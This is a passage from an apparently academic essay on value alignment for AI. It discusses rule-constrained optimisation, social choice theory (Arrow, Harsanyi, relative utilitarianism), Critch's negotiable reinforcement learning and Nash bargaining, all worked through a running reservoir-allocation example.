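4. For each action $a$ available in $s$, calculate $Y(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}$, where $T$ gives the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$.
5. Keep only the actions for which $Y(s,a) \ge \lambda$. (If the duty cannot be fulfilled from $s$ at all, keep every action.)
6. Switch to the best remaining action if that raises the expected reward.
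7. Repeat until nothing changes.

The paper gives a proof that every policy the algorithm produces satisfies the duty, and that the algorithm stops at a local optimum, where no single permitted change increases reward. This can be much worse than the best permitted policy. In one test on a world of six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best permitted policy was worth 78.71. Adding random exploration helped, but on the harder type of duty the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

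The claim that every policy satisfies the duty also seems to have a gap. Suppose a robot at a junction can go straight to its goal or enter a side room that has a high reward and leads only back to the junction. Its current policy is to go straight, so it would still reach the goal after visiting the side room, and entering the room therefore passes the test in step 5. Once the robot adopts that action, it moves back and forth between the junction and the side room forever, because switching back to the old policy would lower its reward. Designers could fix this by recalculating the probability under the new policy before accepting it.

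### Principles from consistent reasons

The algorithm takes the duties as given. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that a machine should not learn duties from behaviour, because facts about what people do don't imply what they ought to do. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and repeated their racist remarks. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson instead derive principles from what it takes to act for a reason. Anyone who thinks certain reasons justify an act must accept that the same reasons justify it for everyone to whom they apply.

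They evaluate action plans of the form "if conditions $C$ hold, do $A$". A plan by agent $a$ passes their generalisation principle only if

$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\big).$$

In words, $a$ can rationally believe it is possible for everyone with these reasons to act on them while $a$'s own reasons still hold and $a$ also acts. A plan to steal a watch because one wants it and can get away with it fails this condition. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and the thief could no longer get away with it.

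Facts are used only at this last step. A plan to use an ambulance's siren whenever that would shorten the trip passes the test only if sirens would still work when every ambulance used them on every trip. Researchers can find out, with help from machine learning, whether drivers would start to ignore the sirens, but the answer does not change the test.

A second principle, respect for autonomy, forbids plans that the agent must believe are incompatible with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. It allows a passer-by to pull a pedestrian out of the path of an unseen car, since the pedestrian meant to cross only if no car was coming. The third principle requires the agent to maximise utility, but only among plans that pass the other two, which is again optimisation inside an admissible set.

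This protects the system against one kind of misspecification, because theft remains unacceptable however many thieves the system observes. It does not protect against false beliefs, so a machine that wrongly expects drivers to keep making way will approve using sirens constantly. The verdict also depends on how someone describes the plan. "Use the siren to get home early on my birthday" would pass, because it applies so rarely that sirens would still work if everyone did it. Kim and colleagues require a plan to state the most general conditions that the agent takes as its justification, which should exclude the birthday. For an autonomous vehicle, they treat the software's designer as the agent, so the safeguard depends on designers being honest about their own reasons.

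### Judging a rule by where it leads

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, take nearly the opposite view of rules. They call a rule a norm, and hold that a norm is aligned with a value to the extent that it moves the world towards states that the value favours. For a value $v$, $\text{Prf}_v(s,s')$ is a number from −1 to 1 for how much better state $s'$ is than state $s$. The alignment of norm $n$ with $v$ is the average of this number over every step of every path that is possible under the norm:

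$$\text{Algn}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|} \text{Prf}_v(s_{d-1}, s_d)}{\sum_{p} |p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the number of steps in path $p$ and $s_0, s_1, \dots$ are the states along it.

Their example is a game in which two players each gain 6 if both cooperate, while a player who defects against a cooperator gains 9 and the cooperator gains nothing. The norms are taxes on these gains. The value is equality, and inequality is the gap between the players' holdings divided by the larger holding. Suppose both players start with 6, the first cooperates, and the second is equally likely to cooperate or defect. One round then gives:

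| Tax | Holdings if the second cooperates | Holdings if the second defects | Alignment with equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 12 | 6, 15 | −0.30 |
| One third of every gain | 10, 10 | 6, 12 | −0.25 |
| 3 on a gain of 6, 5 on a gain of 9 | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | −0.20 |

Without a tax, inequality rises from 0 to 9/15 if the second player defects and stays at 0 otherwise, and the average change in preference is −0.30. The steeper tax does best, and Sierra and colleagues also found it best in ten-round simulations where one player's action was fixed. Under other definitions of equality, the steeper tax often lost its advantage, and under one that counted only a player's own gain, the ranking reversed when that player always cooperated.

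Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, apply a similar measure to a self-driving car. A rule of always driving slowly scores 0 for safety because the car stays in the safe state, and a rule of driving fast when it is safe scores about −0.22. A weakness of the measure is that a rule that kept the car permanently in a dangerous state would also score 0, because the score depends only on changes from the starting state and not on how good that state was. For simplicity, both papers treat all paths or steps as equally likely, although Sierra and colleagues suggest weighting them by probability where it is known.

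A norm in this sense may forbid an act or, like a tax, only change its consequences. In both cases the measure depends on the states the norm leads to, so an error in the preferences over those states can lead designers to choose the wrong norm.

### Learning which reasons count

Dargasz combines explicit duties with learning. Her agent has default rules, each of which links a fact to a duty unless another rule overrides it. One links "someone is in the water" to a duty to rescue, and another links "someone is on the bridge" to a duty not to push. When the agent cannot fulfil both duties, a priority order determines which takes precedence. To carry out the duties, one component blocks forbidden moves, and another, a neural network trained for the task, performs rescues.

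In Dargasz's approach, the agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, who tells it after a mistake which reason it overlooked or ranked wrongly. Makarova and Abbas have engineers write the duty in advance, and Kim and colleagues derive it by argument, whereas Dargasz has the agent build up its rules case by case and takes no side between moral theories. This makes errors easier to correct, since people can read a faulty rule and replace it without retraining a reward model. But the correction comes only after a mistake, so it cannot prevent the harm that first reveals the faulty rule, such as a person drowning.

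In her simulated bridge worlds, a prototype learned the rules and acted on them. The judge was a rule-based program, so the experiments are evidence that an agent can learn a consistent judge's rules, but not that human judges would be consistent or right.

### A floor in the reservoir example

Suppose the water authority rules out any plan that gives a group fewer than 3 points, then picks the remaining plan with the highest recorded total. The Extreme plan gives the fishers 0, so the rule excludes it and the authority chooses Moderate, which is truly the best plan. The town's wrong figure makes no difference, because the fishers' correct figure is enough to exclude Extreme. The authority also still chooses Moderate if it wrongly counts the farmers' points three times.

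This protection depends on at least one accurate warning. If the records also give the fishers 3 points under Extreme, the plan passes with a recorded total of 21, and the authority chooses it even though its true total is 10. The level of the floor matters just as much:

| Floor | Admissible plans on the original records | Choice | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Extreme | 10 |
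| 3 | No change, Moderate | Moderate | 15 |
| 4 | No change | No change | 12 |
| 5 | None | None | – |

A floor of 4 is safe but loses 3 points compared with Moderate. Small errors near the floor can also have large effects. With a floor of 3, recording the fishers' value for Moderate as 2 would exclude the best plan.

Optimisation pressure makes recording errors more dangerous. Suppose the authority's computer searches 1,000 plans that breach the floor, and each breach has an independent 1 per cent chance of being missing from the records. The chance that at least one breach is missing is over 99.99 per cent. If the plans with unrecorded breaches have higher recorded totals than the harmless plans, the computer will choose one of them.

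The authority could use Sierra and colleagues' approach to decide whether to have a floor at all. But on the recorded totals, always taking the highest total raises the score from 12 to 18, while the floor raises it only to 15. The authority would then drop the floor because of the town's wrong figure, which is the error the floor protects against.

### Gaps, conflicts and risk

Rules cover only what their designers thought of. If Moderate floods a village that nobody recorded, a rule that guarantees a minimum for farmers, the town and fishers does not protect the village.

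Hard optimisation also favours plans that exploit loopholes in a rule's wording. Suppose the rule does not define a "group", so the computer can combine the town and the fishers into one group of residents. Their recorded average under Extreme is 4, so the plan passes a floor of 3. Stating a rule's purpose helps only if something other than the optimiser decides whether a plan serves that purpose.

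The usual argument for defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger reason overrides them, is that duties can conflict. With a floor of 5, no plan satisfies all three groups. If the fishers' floor has the lowest priority and is overridden, both Moderate and Extreme become admissible, and the authority picks Extreme. If the authority instead lowers everyone's floor until some plan passes, it chooses No change. The first method therefore removes the protection against the wrong entry. A fixed priority order also ignores how likely and how serious each harm is. Dargasz acknowledges that people's intuitions about the bridge depend on the chance of pushing someone in and the chance of still reaching the drowning person in time.

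Risk is a problem for any absolute rule. If every plan has some small chance of breaking a rule, and a breach is worth $-\infty$, every plan has an expected value of $-\infty$ and the system cannot choose between them. Kim and colleagues avoid this by condemning only interference that the agent must regard as certain. In one of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking passes the autonomy test because the second driver might avoid a crash, however unlikely that is, whereas failing to brake is sure to injure the pedestrian. By the same standard, an act with a 95 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone would pass, and only the utility principle could rule it out.

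The alternative is a threshold, such as the 0.85 in Makarova and Abbas's formula. They say that engineers often derive such numbers from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable. If a threshold applies to each act separately, small risks add up over many acts, as they do for a quantilizer. Their formula avoids this because it covers the whole run from the starting state. But any threshold gives up part of the original idea, because a gain can now justify risking the forbidden result if the risk is small enough.

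### Who sets the rules

The methods rest on different assumptions about moral disagreement. Kim and colleagues appeal to reasoning that any rational agent should accept, so on their view people who reject a sound principle are making a mistake. However, they do not defend the specific principles they use, and they mention that one might maximise the position of the worst-off person instead of the total.

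Sierra and colleagues assume that each society ranks its values and designs norms to promote them, but they leave open how social values arise from individual ones. Barez and Torr warn that the choice between a utilitarian and an egalitarian way of combining preferences can greatly change the result. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) covers only the norms of one given group, which leaves open what a system should do when it serves groups with different norms. A moral judge made up of stakeholders has to reach a single verdict on each case before it can teach an agent. Gabriel favours a fair process that would look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection.

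A common floor of 3 has the same problem, because it requires comparing a fisher's points with a farmer's even though it does not add them up. The authority could instead let each group set a floor on its own scale, but every group would then have a reason to set it high. If the fishers insist on 4, they get No change, the plan they like best. If the farmers then insist on 5, no plan is admissible.

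## Maximising the combined welfare of many people

To combine people's preferences, utilitarians measure how well off each person would be under each plan, add up the numbers for each plan, and choose the plan with the highest total. The water authority did this when it compared recorded totals.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves separates textbook utilitarianism into three claims: that happiness is what makes a life go well, that the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being, and that people ought to do whatever produces the most good. Only the claim about summing concerns aggregation, and a designer can accept it without the other two. For example, a system could add up satisfied preferences instead of happiness, or maximise the sum only among plans that obey certain rules.

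The classical utilitarians said very little to defend adding up people's welfare. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad tendencies for each person affected, but he didn't explain why they should add instead of, for example, giving extra weight to the worse off. In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem showing how little can be done to combine people's welfare without comparing one person's gains with another's, and John Harsanyi proved one that is the strongest argument for adding.

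### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the water authority distrusts its numbers, so it asks each group only to rank the plans and settles each pair by majority vote. If the groups rank the plans by their true values, Moderate beats both of the others. But suppose the fishers preferred Extreme to Moderate:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Extreme | Moderate | No change |
| Town | Moderate | No change | Extreme |
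| Fishers | No change | Extreme | Moderate |

Two groups prefer Extreme to Moderate, two prefer Moderate to No change, and two prefer No change to Extreme. Every plan loses to another, so there is no majority favourite. If the authority starts with Extreme against Moderate and then puts the winner against No change, No change wins. Starting with Moderate against No change leads to Extreme, and starting with No change against Extreme leads to Moderate. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

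The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states his result for a fixed set of alternatives and a finite number of people, each of whom ranks the alternatives, possibly with ties. An aggregation rule turns every such list of rankings into a social preference. Arrow's conditions, in their modern form, are:

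- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible list of individual rankings. (With three people and three alternatives there are 2,197.)
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever the others prefer.
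- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each person ranks $x$ against $y$.

If there are more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies all five.

Majority voting violates only the social-ordering condition. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Weakening the social-ordering condition slightly, so that only strict preference has to be transitive, does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that the rules this allows give each member of some group a veto.

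Restricting the domain is more promising. Majority preferences cannot cycle if the plans lie on a line, here from least to most change, and each group likes a plan less the further it is from its favourite in either direction. The fishers in the table break this pattern by ranking the two ends of the line above the middle, and the designers of a general-purpose system cannot assume that preferences will fit it.

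Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not remove the impossibility if the measurements can't be compared between people. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers whose systems share out scarce resources such as grid capacity, explains which rules become available as designers allow more comparisons between people. It assumes Pareto, independence, equal treatment of everyone, and continuity, which prevents tiny errors in people's measured utilities from reversing a clear social preference.

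| What designers can compare between people | Rule this supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing, though each person's own gains are measurable | None |
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Maximise the position of the worst-off person |
| The sizes of gains and losses | Maximise the sum |
| Both sizes and levels | Maximise the average, adjusted for inequality |

The rule in the second row also needs the requirement that helping a worse-off person at a better-off person's expense never makes the outcome worse, as long as the two do not swap places. If designers relax independence by adding a fixed benchmark outcome, they can multiply people's gains over the benchmark without comparing welfare between people, as in Nash's theory of bargaining.

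### Harsanyi's theorem

The table shows when adding is possible. Harsanyi gave a reason to do it in 1955, and his argument concerns choices under risk. As Greaves states the theorem, it has three premises:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. So does the ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a strong Pareto principle.)

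It follows that there are positive weights $w_i$ such that the overall ranking maximises the expected value of

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x),$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

In outline, the proof starts from the Pareto principle. If two options are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, so overall value can depend only on the list of individual utilities. In an even lottery between two options, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two options, and by premise 2 the lottery's overall value is the average of the two overall values. So averaging two lists of utilities always averages their overall values. The same holds for lotteries with other odds, with weighted averages in place of even ones. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, has this property.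 The strong Pareto principle makes the weights positive.

These premises are attractive for a machine because a system that violates expected utility may make incoherent choices, and one that violates Pareto may choose something worse for everybody. But together they rule out some common moral views. Suppose one lottery gives two people utilities of either (2, 0) or (0, 2), with equal probability, and another gives them either (2, 2) or (0, 0), also with equal probability. Each person has an even chance of getting 2 in both lotteries, so the premises make the lotteries equally good. Someone who cares about equality would prefer the second, which always gives both people the same utility, and must therefore reject a premise, probably Pareto for lotteries.

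The axioms also rule out absolute rights. A forum post, *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, points out that under the continuity axiom, no good is infinitely more valuable than another. A rule that assigns $-\infty$ to a forbidden act violates that axiom.

### The weights depend on the scales

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so a weight has no meaning until someone fixes that unit.

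In the reservoir example, the fishers' recorded values for No change, Moderate and Extreme are 4, 3 and 0. Multiplying them by three gives 12, 9 and 0, which represents exactly the same preferences. But the totals change:

| Plan | Recorded total | Total with the fishers' values tripled |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 20 |
| Moderate | 15 | 21 |
| Extreme | 18 | 18 |

Extreme has the highest recorded total, and Moderate has the highest total after the change. If the authority multiplies the fishers' values by $m$, the totals are $8 + 4m$ for No change, $12 + 3m$ for Moderate and 18 for Extreme. Extreme has the highest total if $m$ is below 2, Moderate if it is between 2 and 4, and No change if it is above 4. Any of the three plans can therefore maximise combined welfare, depending on $m$, which cannot be inferred from the fishers' preferences.

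Harsanyi's other main argument seems to supply equal weights, but it depends on the comparison between people that is in question. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member of society, and argued that this observer would rationally choose the option with the highest total welfare. To choose, the observer would have to compare being a farmer under one plan with being a fisher under another. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

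### Does the sum measure welfare?

Another objection, from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe how a person ranks gambles, also measure how well off the person is.

Suppose each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare, because they dislike risk. One plan gives two people welfare levels of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The unequal plan has more total welfare, 100 against 72, but less total utility, 10 against 12. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights therefore ranks the equal plan higher, whereas a utilitarian maximising total welfare would choose the unequal one.

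Greaves replies on Harsanyi's behalf that the objection assumes a scale of welfare that exists independently of choices under risk. Sen thought introspection could provide one. Greaves thinks that before decision theory existed, words like "well-being" probably had no meaning precise enough to single out one of several possible scales. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose one and ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers several attempts to answer the objection with formal measurement theory. He grants that one of them identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored.

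Greaves's reply is persuasive about what Harsanyi was entitled to claim. For someone designing a machine, though, the utilities themselves matter more than what they are called. If a system learns utilities from people's choices between gambles, their attitudes to risk will affect who gets what, and the designers should decide whether they want that.

### Setting everyone's range from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism is the best-known attempt to put people's utilities on a common scale without judging how much they feel. It assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best, then adds up the utilities across people. Multiplying the fishers' original utilities by three therefore doesn't change the result.

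| Plan | Farmers | Town, as recorded | Fishers | Recorded total | Town, corrected | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Extreme | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The rule picks Moderate when the records are correct, but it still picks Extreme on the original records. The one wrong entry also distorts the town's other two values, because it changes the range the authority measures them against.

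*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives this rule by relaxing Arrow's conditions as little as possible. It requires social preferences to satisfy the expected-utility axioms and strong Pareto, and not to depend on who holds which preferences. Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow tacitly assumed menu independence, meaning that removing an option never changes the ranking of those that remain. Menu independence and independence of irrelevant alternatives cannot both hold alongside the other requirements.

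Their argument for weakening independence uses an example from David Pearce. Four children in a kindergarten would each get 1,001 toys under option $x$ and 1,000 under option $y$. A fifth child has a fatal illness that only $y$ would cure. Four of the five prefer $x$, and a rule based only on how each child ranks $x$ against $y$ cannot take into account how little those four have at stake. Their views of an option in which they themselves died would show how little the extra toy matters by comparison.

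Peitler and Schlag call an option comparable if, for each person, it is exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options, so it doesn't extend anyone's range of utilities. If removing comparable options must not change the ranking, but removing others may, the only possible rule scales each person's utilities to the best and worst *available* options. If they instead weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives in a similar way, the only possible rule scales to the best and worst *conceivable* options. Both proofs assume at least $2n + 4$ possible alternatives for $n$ people, or ten for three groups.

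Relative utilitarianism can lead to very different conclusions from adding up money. In one of their examples, a monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If it must charge both groups the same price, total consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay) rises from \$71,250 to \$82,500. But the students' scaled utility falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the adults' rises only from 0.25 to about 0.33. The rule therefore favours letting the firm charge students less.

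A drawback of the rule is that options nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan for the reservoir that would ruin the farmers, worth −90 to them and 2 to each of the other groups. The farmers' scaled values for No change and Moderate become 0.94 and 0.97, a difference of only 0.03. The true totals become 2.74 for No change and 2.72 for Moderate, and the authority switches to No change because of a plan it would never adopt. The fishers would have a good reason to propose it. Scaling to all conceivable options removes this incentive, but then someone has to decide what counts as conceivable, and including a ruinous plan among them has the same effect.

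Relative utilitarianism also assumes that the distance from worst to best outcome matters equally for everyone. This is still an interpersonal comparison, and it is hard to believe in this case, because a resident who barely cares about the reservoir gets the same range as a fisher whose livelihood depends on it.

### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem applies only if the probabilities are objective or everyone agrees on them. When people differ in their beliefs as well as their preferences, they can agree on a plan for incompatible reasons.

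Suppose the farmers think there is a 90 per cent chance of a dry decade, and the fishers think there is a 10 per cent chance. If a new channel is built, the farmers would gain 3 points and the fishers would lose 5 in a dry decade. In a wet decade, the farmers would lose 5 and the fishers would gain 3. Each group expects to gain $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 5 = 2.2$ points, so by the Pareto principle the channel should be built. But the groups would lose 2 points in total in either case, so a system that adds their points with equal weights will reject the channel whichever forecast it uses.

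Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that this conflict is general. As Peitler and Schlag summarise his results, society's preferences cannot both satisfy Pareto and maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Some economists respond by weakening the rationality requirement, and others by weakening Pareto. Greaves reports a reason that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont gave for weakening Pareto: people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about the facts do not deserve the same deference.

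Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, instead keeps Pareto and works out what it requires of a machine that acts over time for two people with different beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal here if no other policy is better for one of them, by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for the other. Critch proves that every such policy chooses its action at each step to maximise

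$$w_1 P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2 P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2],$$

where $P_j(o)$ is the probability that person $j$'s initial beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. The machine uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person, and it shifts weight towards whoever predicted its observations better.

If two people start with equal weights, and one gave the first observation a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3, multiplying each weight by the probability gives 0.45 and 0.15. The relative weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. After five such observations, the better predictor has 243 times the other's weight. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, but here a good forecast gives a person more influence over the machine's goals.

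*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains the result as a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, more than the 20 each would get from sharing. A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot do this. It either splits the cake whatever its colour or favours one of them so heavily that the other can expect no more than 20. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and the theorem would reduce to Harsanyi's.

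This makes owners more willing to sign up for a shared machine, but whoever loses the bets may regret it. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement depends on people continuing to honour it after the machine has settled their bets. Someone with poor information could lose nearly all influence over the machine, however much its decisions affect them. In the channel example, a plan that is certain to reduce the combined total satisfies the Pareto principle only because at least one group's forecast is badly wrong. Mongin and d'Aspremont's objection seems right in such cases.

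Critch also acknowledges that Pareto-optimality is not enough for a fair agreement, since a policy that ignores one of the two people entirely can be Pareto-optimal. The theorem assumes that each person knows what the other believes, and people may gain by misreporting their beliefs or utilities.

### Which errors the sum survives

Adding people's values together helps when the errors in them are random and independent. Suppose the authority records each of 10,000 people's values for every plan with a typical error of 5 points. The typical error in a plan's average is only 0.05 points. Optimising increases the error, because it tends to select plans whose values are overstated. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, the plan with the highest recorded average among 1,000 equally good plans is overstated by only about 0.16 points on average. With one person instead of 10,000, the overstatement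 would be about 16 points.

Shared errors do not shrink in this way. If everyone forgets to mention drinking water, the average of 10,000 answers is as wrong as a single answer, and a search will favour plans that sacrifice the water. The town's wrong entry may be a shared error, since one omission could affect all its residents' answers.

Errors of scale can be even worse. If 9,999 people use numbers from 0 to 10, their combined values for two plans can differ by at most 99,990. One person whose numbers run from 0 to 1,000,000 can outweigh all of them.

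Hall and colleagues describe more exactly which errors are harmless when designers use a measurable proxy for each person's costs. A sum still ranks every pair of outcomes correctly if the proxy gets each person's zero point wrong or stretches everyone's scale by the same factor, but generally not if the proxy stretches different people's scales by different factors. The worst-off rule tolerates any distortion that preserves order, provided the distortion is the same for everyone. In general, a rule that relies on fewer comparisons is robust to more errors in them.

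In the reservoir example, the rules choose as follows:

| Rule | Original records | Town's entry corrected | Original records, fishers' values tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Extreme | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sum with ranges set from 0 to 1 | Extreme | Moderate | Extreme |
| Majority vote | Extreme | Moderate | Extreme |
| Worst-off group | No change | No change | Moderate |

Majority voting and relative utilitarianism are unaffected by the change of scale, but neither protects against the wrong entry, which moves Extreme from last place to first in the town's ranking. Tripling the fishers' values happens to correct the sum's choice, but only because one distortion offsets another. Like a floor, the worst-off rule avoids Extreme in every case because the fishers' correct 0 counts against it.

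Relative utilitarianism caps the damage that any one person can do, since nobody can add more than 1 to a plan's total, but people can still exaggerate within their range. With the town's entry corrected, the fishers can claim that Moderate is as bad for them as Extreme. Moderate's total then falls from 2.25 to 1.5, and No change, the fishers' favourite plan, wins with 1.8.

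## Seeking fair agreement between people and between moral theories

Contractualism holds that the right principles are those that the people affected could agree to under fair conditions. A rule that adds up welfare, by contrast, can rank plans whether or not those people could accept the result. People who disagree about what makes life good may still agree on principles for a particular matter, such as what an AI system may do on their behalf.

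### Principles that people with different values can accept

In 1971, John Rawls asked which principles people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know neither their own place in society nor their own moral beliefs. T. M. Scanlon later proposed that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. His test compares people's objections one person at a time, so small gains to many people cannot together outweigh one person's serious loss.

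We can apply a rough version of Scanlon's test to the reservoir example by measuring a group's objection to a plan as the number of points by which the plan falls short of that group's best alternative. On the recorded values, the largest objection is 6 points for No change (from the farmers), 3 for Moderate and 4 for Extreme (from the fishers). Moderate's largest objection is therefore the smallest of the three, even with the town's wrong entry in the records. This version is rough because it leaves out objections unrelated to welfare, which Scanlon allows, and because it still compares points between groups.

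Gabriel applies these ideas to AI. He starts from what Rawls called reasonable pluralism, which means that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone. Building a powerful system around that theory would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel looks at three ways to find principles without imposing a theory in this way.

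One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Some support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights protect welfare. But rights against violence, which have wide support, settle few questions, and rights to goods such as health care, which would give a system more guidance, have less support. Gabriel also cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which Jobin and colleagues found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these principles require. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too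 early to speak of a consensus.

Another way to seek fair agreement is to use the veil of ignorance. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want safe AI. More tentatively, he expects them to want AI that leaves room for human control and does not create large gaps between winners and losers. They would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs public services. The remaining way is to vote. Voting can give principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them, but it brings back the paradoxes of social choice.

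Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, use the same approach to criticise two popular targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system to the people it affects. They propose aligning systems with whatever principles a fair process produces. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), such principles must settle the claims of the assistant, its user, its developer and society. Currently, developers often choose the principles privately, drawing on policy guidelines, legal protocols and human rights documents.

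The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, uses this idea to argue for some randomness. If two patients need the only free hospital bed and one has a somewhat stronger claim, a weighted lottery gives the other patient a chance, whereas a fixed ranking gives none.

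### The Nash bargaining solution

A machine needs a definition of agreement that it can compute. The usual choice comes from John Nash, who in 1950 asked what two rational bargainers should settle on. Let $u_i(x)$ be party $i$'s utility from agreement $x$, and let $d_i$ be what that party gets if no agreement is reached. The list of these fallback values is the disagreement point. Among the agreements that leave nobody below their fallback, the Nash solution is the one that maximises the product of the gains:

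$$\max_x \prod_i \big(u_i(x) - d_i\big).$$

Nash proved that, if the parties can also agree on lotteries, only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks an agreement when another available one is better for both parties. It treats parties in identical positions identically. Its result does not change when one party's utility scale gets a new zero point or unit, provided that the party's fallback value changes with it. Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen does not change the result either.

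Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so only proportional gains count. Raising one party's gain from 1 to 2 is as good as raising another's from 5 to 10. This favours compromise without giving absolute priority to the worst off.

In the reservoir example, the result depends on what happens if the groups fail to agree:

| Plan | Recorded values (farmers, town, fishers) | Product if no agreement is worth 0 to each | Gains over the present state |
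|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4, 4, 4 | 64 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Moderate | 7, 5, 3 | 105 | 3, 1, −1 |
| Extreme | 10, 8, 0 | 0 | 6, 4, −4 |

If failing to agree would leave every group with 0, the solution is Moderate. The town's wrong entry has no effect, because the fishers' correct 0 makes the product for Extreme zero whatever the other entries are. If failing to agree would instead leave the present arrangements in place, the fishers would lose a point under Moderate and refuse it, so nothing would change.

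The groups might still reach a deal if they can compensate each other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives compensation for harm as one way to reach an agreement that people see as fair. If the farmers gave the fishers 2 of their points under Moderate, every group would end up with 5 and prefer the deal to the present state. But compensation also removes the protection against the wrong entry. Extreme with compensation gives each group 6 on the recorded values, so a machine using those values would propose it. The town's real representatives would refuse, because they would have to give up 2 points out of a benefit of 8 that does not exist.

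Even without compensation, the protection is fragile. If the authority also records the fishers' value for Extreme as 2 instead of 0, the product becomes $10 \times 8 \times 2 = 160$ and the rule selects Extreme, as it would for any figure above about 1.3. The product is most sensitive to errors in the lowest values, and a computer that searches many plans will tend to find those where someone's low value has been overstated. The fishers can exploit the same sensitivity by claiming that Moderate is worth 1 to them, which cuts its product to 35 and makes the rule select No change, their favourite plan.

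The product and the sum are sensitive to different errors. Tripling all the fishers' values triples every product, so the choice stays the same, although this error did change which plan had the highest total. Adding 3 points to each of the fishers' values doesn't change which plan has the highest total, but if the fallback stays at 0, the products become 112, 210 and 240, and Extreme has the highest. The Nash solution therefore doesn't need a common unit of welfare, but it does require designers to know each person's fallback accurately.

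### Approximating an agreement

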